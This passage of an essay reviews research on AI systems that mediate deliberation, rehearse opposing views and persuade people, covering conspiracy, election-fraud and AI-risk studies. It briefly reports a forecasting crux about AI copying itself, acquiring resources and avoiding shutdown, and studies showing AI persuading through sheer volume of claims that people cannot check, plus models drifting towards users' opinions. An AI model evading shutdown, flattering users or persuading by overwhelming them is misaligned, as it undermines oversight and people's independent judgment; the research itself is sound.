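The distinction between finding agreement and writing it is less sharp than it sounds. Enríquez and colleagues themselves cite the Habermas Machine as an example of AI that identifies emerging consensus. A sentence written by a model may express what five people already believed, while a ranking system selects a few statements from thousands, and its designers decide which divides count. Still, if two people endorse a generated sentence and later disagree about what it commits them to, they can't ask its author what it meant, as they could if a person had written it.

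Discovery also works only where some agreement already exists. It can correct mistaken beliefs about the other side, and Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which giving partisans accurate information about public opinion increased consensus between them. A geologist might learn this way that many creationists want their children to study radiometric dating, but he still wouldn't learn how to resolve his disagreement with them about the age of the Earth.

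### The case for private mediation

Defenders of the Habermas Machine can reply that its privacy removes some of the social pressure of open discussion. This reply has some force by Habermas's own standard, since he wants participants to be free and uncoerced. Enríquez and colleagues note that ideological communities punish members who depart from the shared view. A creationist teacher who finds the dating evidence troubling might say so to a machine, but not at a school meeting where half her church is listening. If she hides her doubts at the meeting, the others will be answering reasons that aren't hers.

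Private mediation can also be one stage in a larger process. Tessler and colleagues limit the machine's job to combining opinions into statements. They assume that people or other systems will collect the opinions and manage any live discussion, perhaps within a broader design. For example, a citizens' assembly could read the machine's statement and then argue about it.

This answers the objection that the machine must replace deliberation, as long as the afternoon session takes place. The 2024 experiments had no such session, so they don't show whether the statement would improve the discussion or end it early. A tired group that already has an acceptable text may see little reason to reopen the question.

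### Facing an opposing view

Other researchers have designed systems that do not aim to produce a joint statement. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CONSIDER, a prototype in which one person argues with an AI system that takes the opposite side.

They take the idea of radical moral disagreement from Lyreskog and colleagues' *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, which lists seven typical features. Incompatible views conflict, persist, provoke strong emotion and move towards extremes. People try to silence the other side, the dispute disrupts communities, and the parties contest what counts as knowledge. Most of these features come in degrees. Only the last is close to the definition of a deep disagreement, so a disagreement can be radical without being deep.

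Hohnen-Ford and colleagues reject the common practice of counting an AI conversation as a success when it moves someone towards the middle of a scale. If a person's answer on immigration drops from 7 to 4, they may have reconsidered, but they may also have been tired or have deferred to the machine. CONSIDER aims instead to help people clarify their values. Its rationale comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which gives three reasons to engage with an opposing view:

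- It may be true.
- It may be false but contain part of the truth.
- Even if it is wholly false, answering it helps people understand their own view, which could otherwise become "dead dogma".

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues correctly point out that none of these benefits requires the parties to converge. But the first two require a person to recognise a truth in the opposing view, and the creationist will use her own evidential standard to look for it. Only the third benefit is available no matter how little the parties share.

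Suppose a user picks abortion from CONSIDER's list of topics. An AI agent asks them to choose a specific aspect, such as whether the law should allow abortion after a certain week. It then asks what they believe, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary for them to correct. A second agent uses the summary to create a profile of an opponent, with core values, commitments the opponent will not give up, and a main reason for rejecting the user's position. A third agent argues as that opponent, asks questions, and tries to establish whether the two sides disagree about facts or about which values matter most. Finally, several models analyse the transcript and show the user where the sides agreed, where they might have agreed, and how far the user acknowledged uncertainty.

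The opponent has a fixed profile because language models tend to accommodate the person they are talking to. An improvised opponent might drift towards the user's opinions, or say the opposite of whatever the user said.

CONSIDER is mostly a design so far, and nobody has yet measured whether it clarifies anyone's values. Sixteen experts who tried it at a seminar in February 2026 worried that users might treat the conversation as a contest, come to prefer it to arguing with people, or harden their views because being challenged feels like an attack. The prototype also cannot look anything up, so it may miss false claims.

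An experiment with a different chatbot gives the idea some indirect support. According to the Social Science Research Council, people who chatted with a bot that argued against them ended up with less extreme views than people who chatted about a non-political topic. When the bot also accepted other positions and asked questions, participants felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them and were more willing to talk across the partisan divide. CONSIDER similarly combines challenge with questions, though it does not aim to make views less extreme.

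Another problem is that Mill himself thought people should hear an opposing view from someone who believes it. A language model can produce a fluent defence of Genesis that no creationist would recognise as her own. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues acknowledge that the opposing views may come from a narrow range of moral outlooks. Researchers could check the profiles by showing them to people who hold those views.

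### Rehearsing reasons

In *Bridging the Divide*, Willis (2026) makes a more general version of the argument that AI can make disagreement easier. Willis calls for "low-risk epistemic spaces", where people can test reasons and explore opposing views without the social consequences of doing so in front of others. People avoid some disagreements because they fear for their reputation or relationships. A language model can help with these because it isn't a colleague or relative. It can also give the explanations that people from marginalised groups otherwise have to keep repeating.

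Willis thinks that language models can point out to two people in a deep disagreement that they are using different frameworks, and can make them more aware of their own reasoning. The models can also pass on information without giving either person an incentive to misinform the other.

The case of Anna and Ben shows how such an incentive could arise between honest, rational people. Suppose Anna controls the source that Ben distrusts, and it always reports either *p* or not-*p*. Ben thinks the source has a 0.7 probability of reporting not-*p* if *p* is true and 0.4 if *p* is false. A report of *p* would therefore lower his probability for *p* from 0.50 to 0.33, while a report of not-*p* would raise it to (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.64. If Anna is convinced of *p* and wants Ben to believe it too, she does better by having the source lie and report not-*p*.

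A system with no stake in what Ben believes could pass on the honest report. But the report would still lower his probability for *p*, unless the system deceived him in another way, by hiding where the report came from. AI could therefore keep the exchange honest without bringing Anna and Ben closer to agreement. It would help more by telling them that they disagree about the source, because they could then discuss the source's record.

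*Bridging Divides and Building Resilience*, a published reply to Willis, accepts that such tools can be useful but questions how far their benefits will reach. The people who most need the practice may not want it, and what they rehearse in private may not carry over into a real argument. They may still fear for their jobs or friendships when they speak in public. The creationist teacher, for example, might learn to explain her doubts very well to a chatbot but still say nothing at school.

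### Reporting that nobody converged

Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe a system for policymakers that treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting. Given a policy problem, a language model proposes stakeholders, each with a demographic profile and a system of values. AI agents play these stakeholders and debate. An agent that objects must quote the argument it is targeting, and a side that doesn't answer an objection concedes. The software uses the resulting network of arguments to work out which proposals survive. It then evaluates each position under several value systems and measures, including the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

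These rules suit a deep disagreement quite well. An agent playing the creationist could answer every objection from scripture, so neither side would have to concede. The report could then show where the two kinds of answer diverge. A school official might learn more from that than from a paragraph both agents could accept.

But a debate between the agents resolves nothing for the people they represent. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say nobody should treat the output as a public consultation, and that experts need to interpret the reasons it contains. They also warn that later stages cannot recover a voice the first stage left out. They describe several ways of using the system but give no figures on how closely its simulated stakeholders resemble real ones. Habermolt's representatives sounded too much alike even after interviewing their users, so agents that have never interviewed the people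 they represent may do worse.

### A chatbot before the discussion

The best evidence for helping people examine a disagreement comes from the American experiment in which Haiwen Li, Revel and colleagues had some people talk with a chatbot before a group discussion. Its design separates the chatbot's effect from the effect of just reflecting beforehand.

Each participant considered one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring some Medicaid recipients to work, study or do community service, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. They read a short factual briefing and rated their agreement with the policy. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It was instructed not to argue for either side, praise or criticise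 the person's position, or try to make them more moderate. If someone asked for a fact, it suggested a search.

Others spent the seven minutes writing answers to the same questions on their own, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then joined two people from the same condition for a ten-minute text discussion without AI. In the final sample, 128 groups had used the chatbot, 132 had reflected alone and 131 had watched the video.

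Revel and colleagues scored the discussions with a version of the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003. The index draws on Habermas's ideas about good argument. A language model scored each relevant message on seven dimensions, and a group's score was the average of its messages' totals.

| Dimension | What a high score requires | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Responding to others' points | 0–1 |
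| Level of justification | At least two complete links from reasons to proposals | 0–3 |
| Content of justification | Appealing to the common good | Several codes |
| Respect for groups | Speaking positively of the people affected | 0–2 |
| Respect for demands | Speaking positively of others' proposals | 0–2 |
| Respect for counterarguments | Acknowledging and valuing opposing arguments | 0–3 |
| Constructive politics | Offering a compromise or seeking common ground on the policy | 0–2 |

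The message "I'm against it" scores low. In one high-scoring message, the writer acknowledged that live facial recognition had advantages, objected that it scans everyone, and suggested searches after an incident, backed by a warrant, instead.

The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, so about 62% of them scored above the median video group. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had reflected alone, which did not differ detectably from the video groups. Among the 303 groups whose members started on opposite sides, the chatbot groups led the video groups by 0.38 standard deviations and the reflection groups by 0.30. Among the 88 one-sided groups, the chatbot had almost no benefit.

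The contrast between divided and one-sided groups is uncertain. For one-sided groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.27 points below the video groups to 0.32 points above, which includes the 0.27-point gain in the divided groups. A larger sample of one-sided groups might have shown a benefit too.

The scores also deserve some caution because the same model, Gemma 4, ran the reflection chats and judged the discussions, so it may have favoured a style it had encouraged. A second Google model gave the groups similar scores, with a correlation of 0.88. Human raters checked 108 messages, and their total scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70, but their scores for respect for groups showed almost no correlation with Gemma's. The overall result is more reliable than any account of which kind of good behaviour produced it. None of the seven dimensions on its own showed a statistically significant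 gain over the video groups.

Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported understanding their opponents' reasons better than people who had reflected alone or watched the video. They also felt more empathy for opponents than those who had reflected alone, but not significantly more than those who had watched the video. These measures partly address Sætra's complaint about what the Habermas Machine experiments left out. However, the effects were small, and after ten minutes of real discussion the three groups looked similar on most of the measures.

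The chatbot affected when people changed their positions more than how far they moved. After reflection, 30% of chatbot users had changed their position on the seven-point scale, compared with 23% of those who had reflected alone and 17% of those who had watched the video. By the end of the discussion, average total movement was about the same in all three conditions, which is some reassurance that the chatbot wasn't steering people. The gap between the most extreme members of a group narrowed during discussion in every condition, and it narrowed most in the chatbot groups.

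In one example, a participant strongly opposed live facial recognition because of concerns about privacy and consent. The chatbot asked how a supporter might weigh privacy against the ability to identify a suspect in a crowd. In the discussion, the participant acknowledged that the technology could help catch criminals and find missing people, but opposed it as strongly as before. An experimenter who measured only changes of opinion would have missed this improvement.

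Unaided writers admitted gaps in their knowledge almost twice as often as chatbot users (42% versus 22%), yet their discussions were no better than the video groups'. Admitting ignorance in writing may do little good unless someone follows it up. In one chatbot conversation, a supporter of the Medicaid requirement conceded that they couldn't explain how it would work. The chatbot asked how the requirement fitted with their earlier remark that health leads to wealth. The supporter noticed that the requirement was circular, because people need health to work and must work to keep their healthcare, and later raised the problem with the group.

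### When the parties share no evidential standard

This experiment didn't test disputes about what counts as evidence, and all participants began with the same briefing. Even so, the method has an advantage for deep disagreements because it doesn't depend on finding a statement that both parties accept. A creationist can work out why she trusts Genesis on the age of the Earth but trusts laboratories about medicine. A geologist can find out which of his beliefs about decay rates he could defend and which he has taken on trust. If they then meet, they may get to their real disagreement sooner, without a long argument about meteorites first.

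The quality index also works across evidential standards to some extent. A message earns credit for linking a proposal to reasons, whether or not the other side accepts them. The creationist could score highly with two complete arguments from scripture, and the geologist with two from physics, but high scores wouldn't mean they were any closer to settling their dispute. The index does favor agreement somewhat because it rewards compromise, so someone who explains why no compromise is possible loses points, however courteous the explanation.

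Neutrality is harder here than in a discussion of Medicaid. The chatbot helps people separate what they know from what they assume, but the creationist will say she knows the Bible is reliable, and the geologist will call that an assumption. If the chatbot treats it as an assumption, it has adopted the geologist's standard. It could ask each of them how they know and let them decide which claims are assumptions, which is closer to what a good human mediator would do. CONSIDER has a similar problem when it assesses how much users acknowledge uncertainty, because someone who is certain of a hinge commitment will seem to lack humility.

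CONSIDER distinguishes disputes over facts from conflicts over values, but this also leaves out disputes over sources, such as the one between the geologist and the creationist. A tool for deep disagreements would need to identify these disputes explicitly, as Willis suggests when he asks language models to flag different frameworks.

Better understanding may not bring the two closer, and it could push them further apart. If the creationist discovers that far more of her life depends on her trust in Genesis than she had realised, she has a new reason to protect that trust. On Mill's view she has still gained something, because she now understands what she believes, but designers who score a mediator on agreement would count the mediation as a failure.

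### Who makes the decision?

The obvious objection is that communities have to act. A school board can't respond to a dispute over the science syllabus by reporting that both sides now understand it better. Tessler and colleagues give a real example of delay. In the early 2000s, Americans began to question how their country allocated kidneys for transplant, and patients, experts and advocates took part in repeated public consultations. These led to a widely praised new formula that weighed ten variables, but the process took 20 years.

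Supporters of examination can reply that they never meant it to replace decisions. Enríquez and colleagues say they are concerned with the quality of reasoning before any vote, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues leave the choice to officials. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas would not object to a vote either, because a decision that follows a proper discussion can be presumed rational and the losing side can go on contesting it. The board can hear both sides, vote that evening and review the syllabus in three years.

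So the objection is wrong if it means that examining a disagreement prevents people from deciding, but it is stronger as a demand for evidence. The groups in Revel's experiment did not have to decide anything, so the experiment doesn't show whether their better discussions would have led to better decisions, or to decisions that the losers would accept more readily. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to accept unfavourable outcomes from a process they considered fair. That finding may not apply to a creationist who thinks the board listened politely and then relied on the wrong source of truth.

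Someone also has to write the text that people vote on. Revel and Pénigaud's original proposal for AI "reflectors", in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), included a second stage in which AI would synthesize people's reflections. The experiment tested only the first stage. A school board could have its members reflect with a chatbot, argue with each other, and only then ask the Habermas Machine for a draft. That draft might record only a meta-consensus, meaning agreement about what the dispute is and which options are legitimate. Neither team has tested this sequence. It is attractive mainly because members would have heard one another's reasons first-hand before reading the draft, so they would be better able to notice what it left out.

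## Do the successes reach disputes about evidence and first principles?

If a school board went through all of these steps and every member endorsed the draft, an observer still couldn't tell whether the board had overcome a deep disagreement or had never had one. The topic alone wouldn't settle it. A reasonable test for any experiment has three parts:

- Did the parties reject each other's sources or principles on the disputed question?
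- Did the researchers measure this, or did they infer it from the topic?
- Had it changed by the end?

The last part matters because a belief can change in several ways. Suppose the creationist comes to believe that the Earth is billions of years old. She may have decided that the "days" of Genesis were long ages, and so changed her mind by her own standard. She may have changed her standard by coming to trust radiometric dating over scripture. Or she may view both sources as she did before and be unable to say why she now believes in an old Earth. If researchers asked her only about the Earth's age, they would record the same result in all three cases.

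### Policy questions

Most mediation experiments have used policy questions. Tessler and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with a position and why, but not which sources they would trust on it. The participants probably agreed on much of the evidence and many basic values. Two people who disagree about the minimum wage will usually accept the same pay statistics, and both will consider a rise in poverty bad. The team's vetting of the questions may also have removed some of the disputes in which people agree least on evidence and values.

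A policy question can still conceal a deep disagreement. One person may oppose net zero because of the cost, and another because she rejects climate science. Both would give the same rating, so if their group moved towards net zero, its score wouldn't show which kind of opponent had moved. The lack of movement on Brexit doesn't show that the disagreement is deep either, because people can keep their position out of loyalty while accepting the same trade figures as their opponents.

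Affirmative action quotas would be a better test case. Researchers could ask participants, before and after mediation, whether a group can have a moral claim that goes beyond the claims of its members. If supporters and opponents of quotas disagreed on that question both times but still endorsed a joint statement, the mediator would have found common ground across a deep disagreement without narrowing it. If their answers moved closer together, that would be some evidence against Fogelin's claim that argument cannot resolve deep disagreements.

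### Conspiracy theories

People who distrust official sources are a harder test, because someone who thinks the government staged an event has a reason to discount the government's evidence about it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts to debunk conspiracy theories had failed because the counterevidence was too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people may believe the same one for different reasons.

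The team recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model instructed to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was unsupported. The conversations lasted about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about a neutral topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

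In the first of two studies, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group; in the second, it fell by 19% and 3%. On the 100-point scale, the conversations lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control chats in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. When the team contacted these participants again after ten days and two months, the effect had not faded. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

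These are large effects for beliefs that many psychologists had thought almost immune to evidence. But the participants may not have rejected the sources the AI relied on. They had offered evidence for their theories, and the AI answered that evidence. Suppose someone thinks the moon landings were fake because the flag seems to wave. The AI can point to the horizontal rod holding the flag out, visible in the photographs, and explain that a flag swings for longer without air to slow it. She can follow this without trusting NASA, because it relies on physics and photographs she already accepts.

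Costello and colleagues measured something close to the depth of disagreement. In their second study, participants who trusted institutions less changed their beliefs less, as did those for whom the conspiracy theory was more important to their view of the world. Among those who rated it most important, the estimated effect was 5.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4. So the conversations had the least effect on the people most likely to disagree deeply with the AI, though they probably still had some.

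This also suggests that few participants resembled Ben, who became less confident of *p* each time his distrusted source reported it. If most believers had treated the AI's evidence that way, the conversations would have strengthened their beliefs. The team instead estimated that average belief fell by 7 to 21 points in every subgroup they examined. Some individuals may still have moved the other way, and general trust in institutions is only a rough guide to how someone regards a particular source, since a person may distrust the government and still believe an engineer. The team also used institutional trust only to predict who would change their mind, and did not examine whether that trust itself changed.

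### Stolen elections

In disputes over election fraud, distrusting officials is nearly the same as believing the fraud claim. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. In some conversations, the AI tailored its information to the person's specific claims. In others, it also tailored its arguments to the person's values. The team compared these with conversations in which the AI contradicted the person but was instructed not to use reasoning or counterevidence, and, in a second experiment, with a chat about cats and dogs.

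Both kinds of tailored conversation reduced people's confidence in their claims, but the effects were much smaller than in the earlier work. Tailored information lowered belief that fraud had changed the result by 3.7 points out of 100 compared with bare contradiction, and by 3.6 points compared with the chat about pets. Hopkins and colleagues found no significant difference between tailoring to information and tailoring to values. The estimate favoured information by 1.3 points, but the plausible range ran from a small advantage for values to nearly four points for information. In both kinds of conversation, the AI argued that the fraud claims were unsupported, so the comparison cannot show that appeals to values work without facts.

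The team also report that the strongest deniers moved most. But people who start near the top of a scale have the most room to fall, and some will give a lower number the second time whatever they talked about, so they should be compared with equally strong deniers in the other conditions. On that comparison, most of the team's supplementary models show no significant relation between starting belief and the size of the effect, and one suggests that tailored information worked less well on stronger deniers. When the team split the first sample, the effect was 4.2 points for "die-hards" and 3.3 for everyone else, a difference that could easily be chance.

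The most telling result is that neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on whether participants expected votes to be counted fairly in the upcoming 2024 election. If they had come to trust election officials, they would probably have been more hopeful about that count too. Some seem to have revised a conclusion about 2020 but kept the distrust that had helped produce it.

But that distrust may be changeable. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that factual information raised Republicans' confidence in US elections generally, in the 2020 result and in the coming 2024 election. The effects were between 0.6 and 0.8 standard deviations, several times larger than those in the fraud conversations, and were still present two weeks later. The researchers conclude that even beliefs tied to partisan identity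 respond to "credible factual information". But if participants found the information credible, they already trusted a source that the researchers also trusted, or came to trust one during the study.

These AI systems acted as advocates rather than mediators. Each argued with one person at a time for a conclusion the researchers had chosen in advance, and nobody asked it to represent the believer's side fairly. A mediator could use the same technique of answering each person's own evidence with both parties. Whether this would bring them closer is unknown, since these experiments tried it on only one side.

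### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that used AI to look for common ground between Israelis and Palestinians from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. The team ran it with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations. More than 100 peacebuilders took part, and the organisers treated them as three groups: Palestinians from the West Bank or Gaza, Palestinians with Israeli citizenship, and Israeli Jews.

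The three groups first held separate online dialogues and then a joint one. Participants wrote anonymous answers to a set of prompts and voted on a sample of each other's answers. Software estimated how they would have voted on the rest, then looked for answers with support in every group. One measure was an answer's lowest level of support in any group, so an answer with 95% support in two groups and 40% in the third would score 40%. Language models condensed the best answers into short statements, keeping the participants' wording where possible. Israeli and Palestinian reviewers checked the statements, and the participants voted on the final versions.

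About 120 people joined the final dialogue. They agreed on five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% support in every group, and ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. They also agreed on five messages to people in the region, each with at least 84% support in every group. Konya and colleagues warn that methods like theirs favour vague statements, and one message, a call to condemn violence and promote human dignity, is vague. But the message with the lowest support, at 84%, was a specific call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements.

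The wider conflict surely includes deep disagreements, but these participants may have had few. Before the joint dialogue, all three groups had separately named peace, equality and human life among their values. Their "red lines", the actions that would prevent further dialogue, also overlapped. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had said that they themselves would not talk about deporting Palestinians. Konya and colleagues published selected results that had helped the process, so the full lists may have matched less well. The final statements were also mostly demands and commitments, which people could support without agreeing about the history of the conflict or whose reports of it to believe. The team report no measure of whether the groups trusted each other's sources.

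Konya and colleagues say that the participants do not represent their societies. They were volunteers who already worked for peace, and the general public may hold more entrenched views. People who make a career of working with the other side have usually accepted that it has legitimate claims, which many Israelis and Palestinians dispute. Agreement of 84% among such people is poor evidence of what other Israelis and Palestinians would endorse. It still had some value, because even many peacebuilders had doubted that a constructive joint dialogue was possible. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the participants would have reached the same list without AI.

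One episode in the project does bear on first principles. Israeli Jewish participants had named justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 as a red line. Some of the Israeli and Palestinian organisers who reviewed this worried that it would also rule out explaining why the attack had happened. They then distinguished justifying the attack, which means claiming it was morally right, from explaining it, which means analysing its causes. Participants could now begin a difficult point with "I won't justify [X], but an explanation is...". This small meta-consensus on what people could legitimately discuss removed an obstacle without requiring either side to give up a principle. People reached it by talking to each other. A language model might well be able to suggest such distinctions, but here it was used to condense statements.

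### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The clearest measurement of a clash over evidential standards comes from a project run by human moderators. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. Eleven were sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with outstanding records of prediction, and eleven were specialists concerned about the risk.

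The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, whereas the Habermas Machine's participants spent about 15 minutes on a question. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussions contributed little to even this modest change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to increased attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

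Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, traces part of the dispute to differences in worldview. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were of little use in forecasting.

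A disagreement about how much weight to give such arguments is a disagreement about evidential standards. But one reader of the summary reasonably objected that if the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments only about AI, this may be special pleading rather than a general standard. Researchers could check by asking both groups to assess arguments of the same form about another subject.

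The participants also searched for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds. The crux expected to bring them closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Two participants, under the pseudonyms Yael and Blake, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and 0.2% respectively. If a group did find this, Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would, so the gap between them would widen to about 30 percentage points. If no group did, Yael would become less worried and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Taking both possibilities into account, the researchers expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap.

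Another crux concerned whom to trust. Participants considered whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would, by 2030, halve their own estimates of the risk. A participant called Riley would lower an estimate of 30% to 15% if they did, and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Riley and Claire are in much the same position as Anna and Ben, since the same report would be strong evidence for one and no evidence for the other.

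Still, both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass humans at most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Their median forecasts were also closer, at 40% and 30%, when the researchers asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years. Both groups accepted accuracy as a test of forecasting, so they have a shared way to compare their methods, at least on questions that resolve soon.

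So far, that test has not produced a winner. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier tournament, specialists and superforecasters barely changed each other's views over four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions from that tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and that both had underestimated AI progress.

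An AI system might have suggested better cruxes to the forecasters. In Mellers, Yuan and colleagues' *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, AI helped opposing scientists with a dispute about how much minorities stand out to observers. Scientists in such a dispute can design an experiment together and accept its result. But the forecasters spent eight weeks looking for a decisive test, and the one they found was expected to resolve about 5% of their disagreement. AI could speed up that search, but this would help only if a much better test exists.

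### Why people changed their minds

The conspiracy believers did shift their views, and there are three ways to interpret this. The disagreement may never have been deep, and ordinary evidence was enough. It may have been deep, in which case evidence can do more to resolve deep disagreements than Fogelin thought. Or the AI may have persuaded people without appealing to any shared standard, which is roughly what Wittgenstein thought happens when people have no more reasons to give.

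The view that most of these disagreements were shallow fits the conversations well. Costello and colleagues suggest that believers may simply not have met good enough counterevidence before. This view also explains why the effects were smaller among people who distrusted institutions, since they would accept fewer of the facts the AI presented. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, which is what one would hope for if people were responding to good evidence. These were only 1.2% of cases, though, and the AI may have had less to say against a true theory.

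The evidence for the more ambitious view, that evidence can resolve deep disagreements, is suggestive at best. People's belief in a conspiracy theory weakened a little even when the theory was extremely important to their worldview. The conversations also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that they hadn't covered, by about three points on average, and most of that reduction remained two months later. Pritchard would expect something like this if the AI had changed enough ordinary beliefs to weaken a more general distrust. But the Republicans in the fraud experiments seem to have kept their distrust of the next election, and Costello and colleagues did not test people who were active in conspiracy groups.

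Evidence from 2026 makes persuasion without a shared standard harder to rule out. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which AI systems and humans tried to change people's minds about UK policies in text conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters. They outperformed the debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale.

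The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the team made the AI write at human length and speed, the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were also poor at spotting inaccuracy. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

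Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim may add a little weight. A longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may treat a long list as a sign that the case is strong, without assessing the claims. In the first two cases people are still using their own standards, but in the third they have been given very little reason to change their minds. The team cannot tell from its data which of these was happening.

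The fraud experiments help slightly, because they included an AI that contradicted people without giving them evidence. Contradiction alone had no detectable effect on people's certainty about their specific claims, and tailored information reduced that certainty by 4.6 points more than contradiction did. But in the second experiment, the two approaches did not differ significantly in their effect on the broader question of whether fraud had changed the result. The comparison also doesn't show whether the quantity of claims mattered, since a conversation full of facts contains more claims as well as better reasons.

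How long an effect lasts doesn't settle the matter either. The drop in conspiracy belief held up for two months. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But an effect can fade because people forget a good reason or hear a reply to it, and people can keep for years a belief they got from an impressive list.

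The disagreement with most of the conspiracy believers was probably shallow, since the AI worked from evidence they had raised themselves. Nobody has yet shown that a conversation with AI resolved a disagreement between parties who demonstrably rejected each other's sources. The dispute about AI risk is the closest thing to a documented clash of standards, and eight weeks of careful argument between people barely narrowed it.

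### Measuring standards as well as beliefs

Researchers could separate the three interpretations by asking people how they would weigh the evidence before they hear it. Suppose a woman is 80% confident that fraud changed the 2020 result in her state. When asked, she says an audit would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong if there had been no such fraud, and a 60% chance if there had been. By Bayes' rule, a clean audit should lower her confidence to (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.73. If the AI then tells her about a clean audit and her confidence falls to about 73%, her own standard explains the change.

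Now suppose she answers 90% to both questions, because she thinks the auditors would cover up any fraud. A clean audit should then leave her at 80%. If she drops to 60% after the conversation, either she has changed her mind about the auditors or something else has moved her. The researchers can find out which by asking the two questions again. If her view of the auditors has changed, they can ask her why, and check whether she applies her new view to an audit the AI never mentioned. Perhaps she learned that people she already trusted had carried out the audit. In Lynch and Silva's sense, the AI would then have given her a reason.

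The researchers could test the effect of quantity by varying both the number of claims and their sources. Some participants would hear claims from sources they had said they accepted, and others would hear the same number from sources they had said they rejected. Every claim could be true, so the researchers would not have to mislead anyone.

| Interpretation | View of the sources beforehand | What changes the belief | View of the sources afterwards |
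|---|---|---|---|
| The disagreement was never deep | Accepts them | Evidence, by about as much as the person's own answers imply | Much the same |
| Deep disagreements respond to evidence | Rejects them | Reasons to reconsider the sources, based on things the person already accepts | Changed, including for new cases |
| Persuasion without a shared standard | Rejects them | More claims, even from rejected sources | Unchanged, or changed for no reason the person can give |

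People are not very good at stating probabilities, so the method would work better for averages over many participants than for individuals. The questions might also make people think harder about their sources, which could change the result. The researchers could check for this by not asking some participants the questions.

Mediation experiments could ask both parties the same questions before the mediation starts. The geologist and the creationist would each say how likely laboratories would be to report an old Earth if it were young. If the geologist says "almost impossible" and the creationist says "just as likely as if it were old", the researchers have measured a disagreement about how reliable the laboratories are.

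## Do AI-written consensus statements keep minority views?

Suppose ten parents tell an AI mediator what they think of a plan to teach radiometric dating at their children's school. Seven support it. Two oppose it because the equipment costs too much, and one, a creationist, opposes it because it contradicts Genesis. A group statement could lose her view in three ways. It could mention the cost and omit Genesis. It could say that "some families value their traditions", which turns her claim about what is true into a request for tolerance. Or it could report her view accurately, but she could then move towards the majority's view, so the next draft would no longer include her objection.

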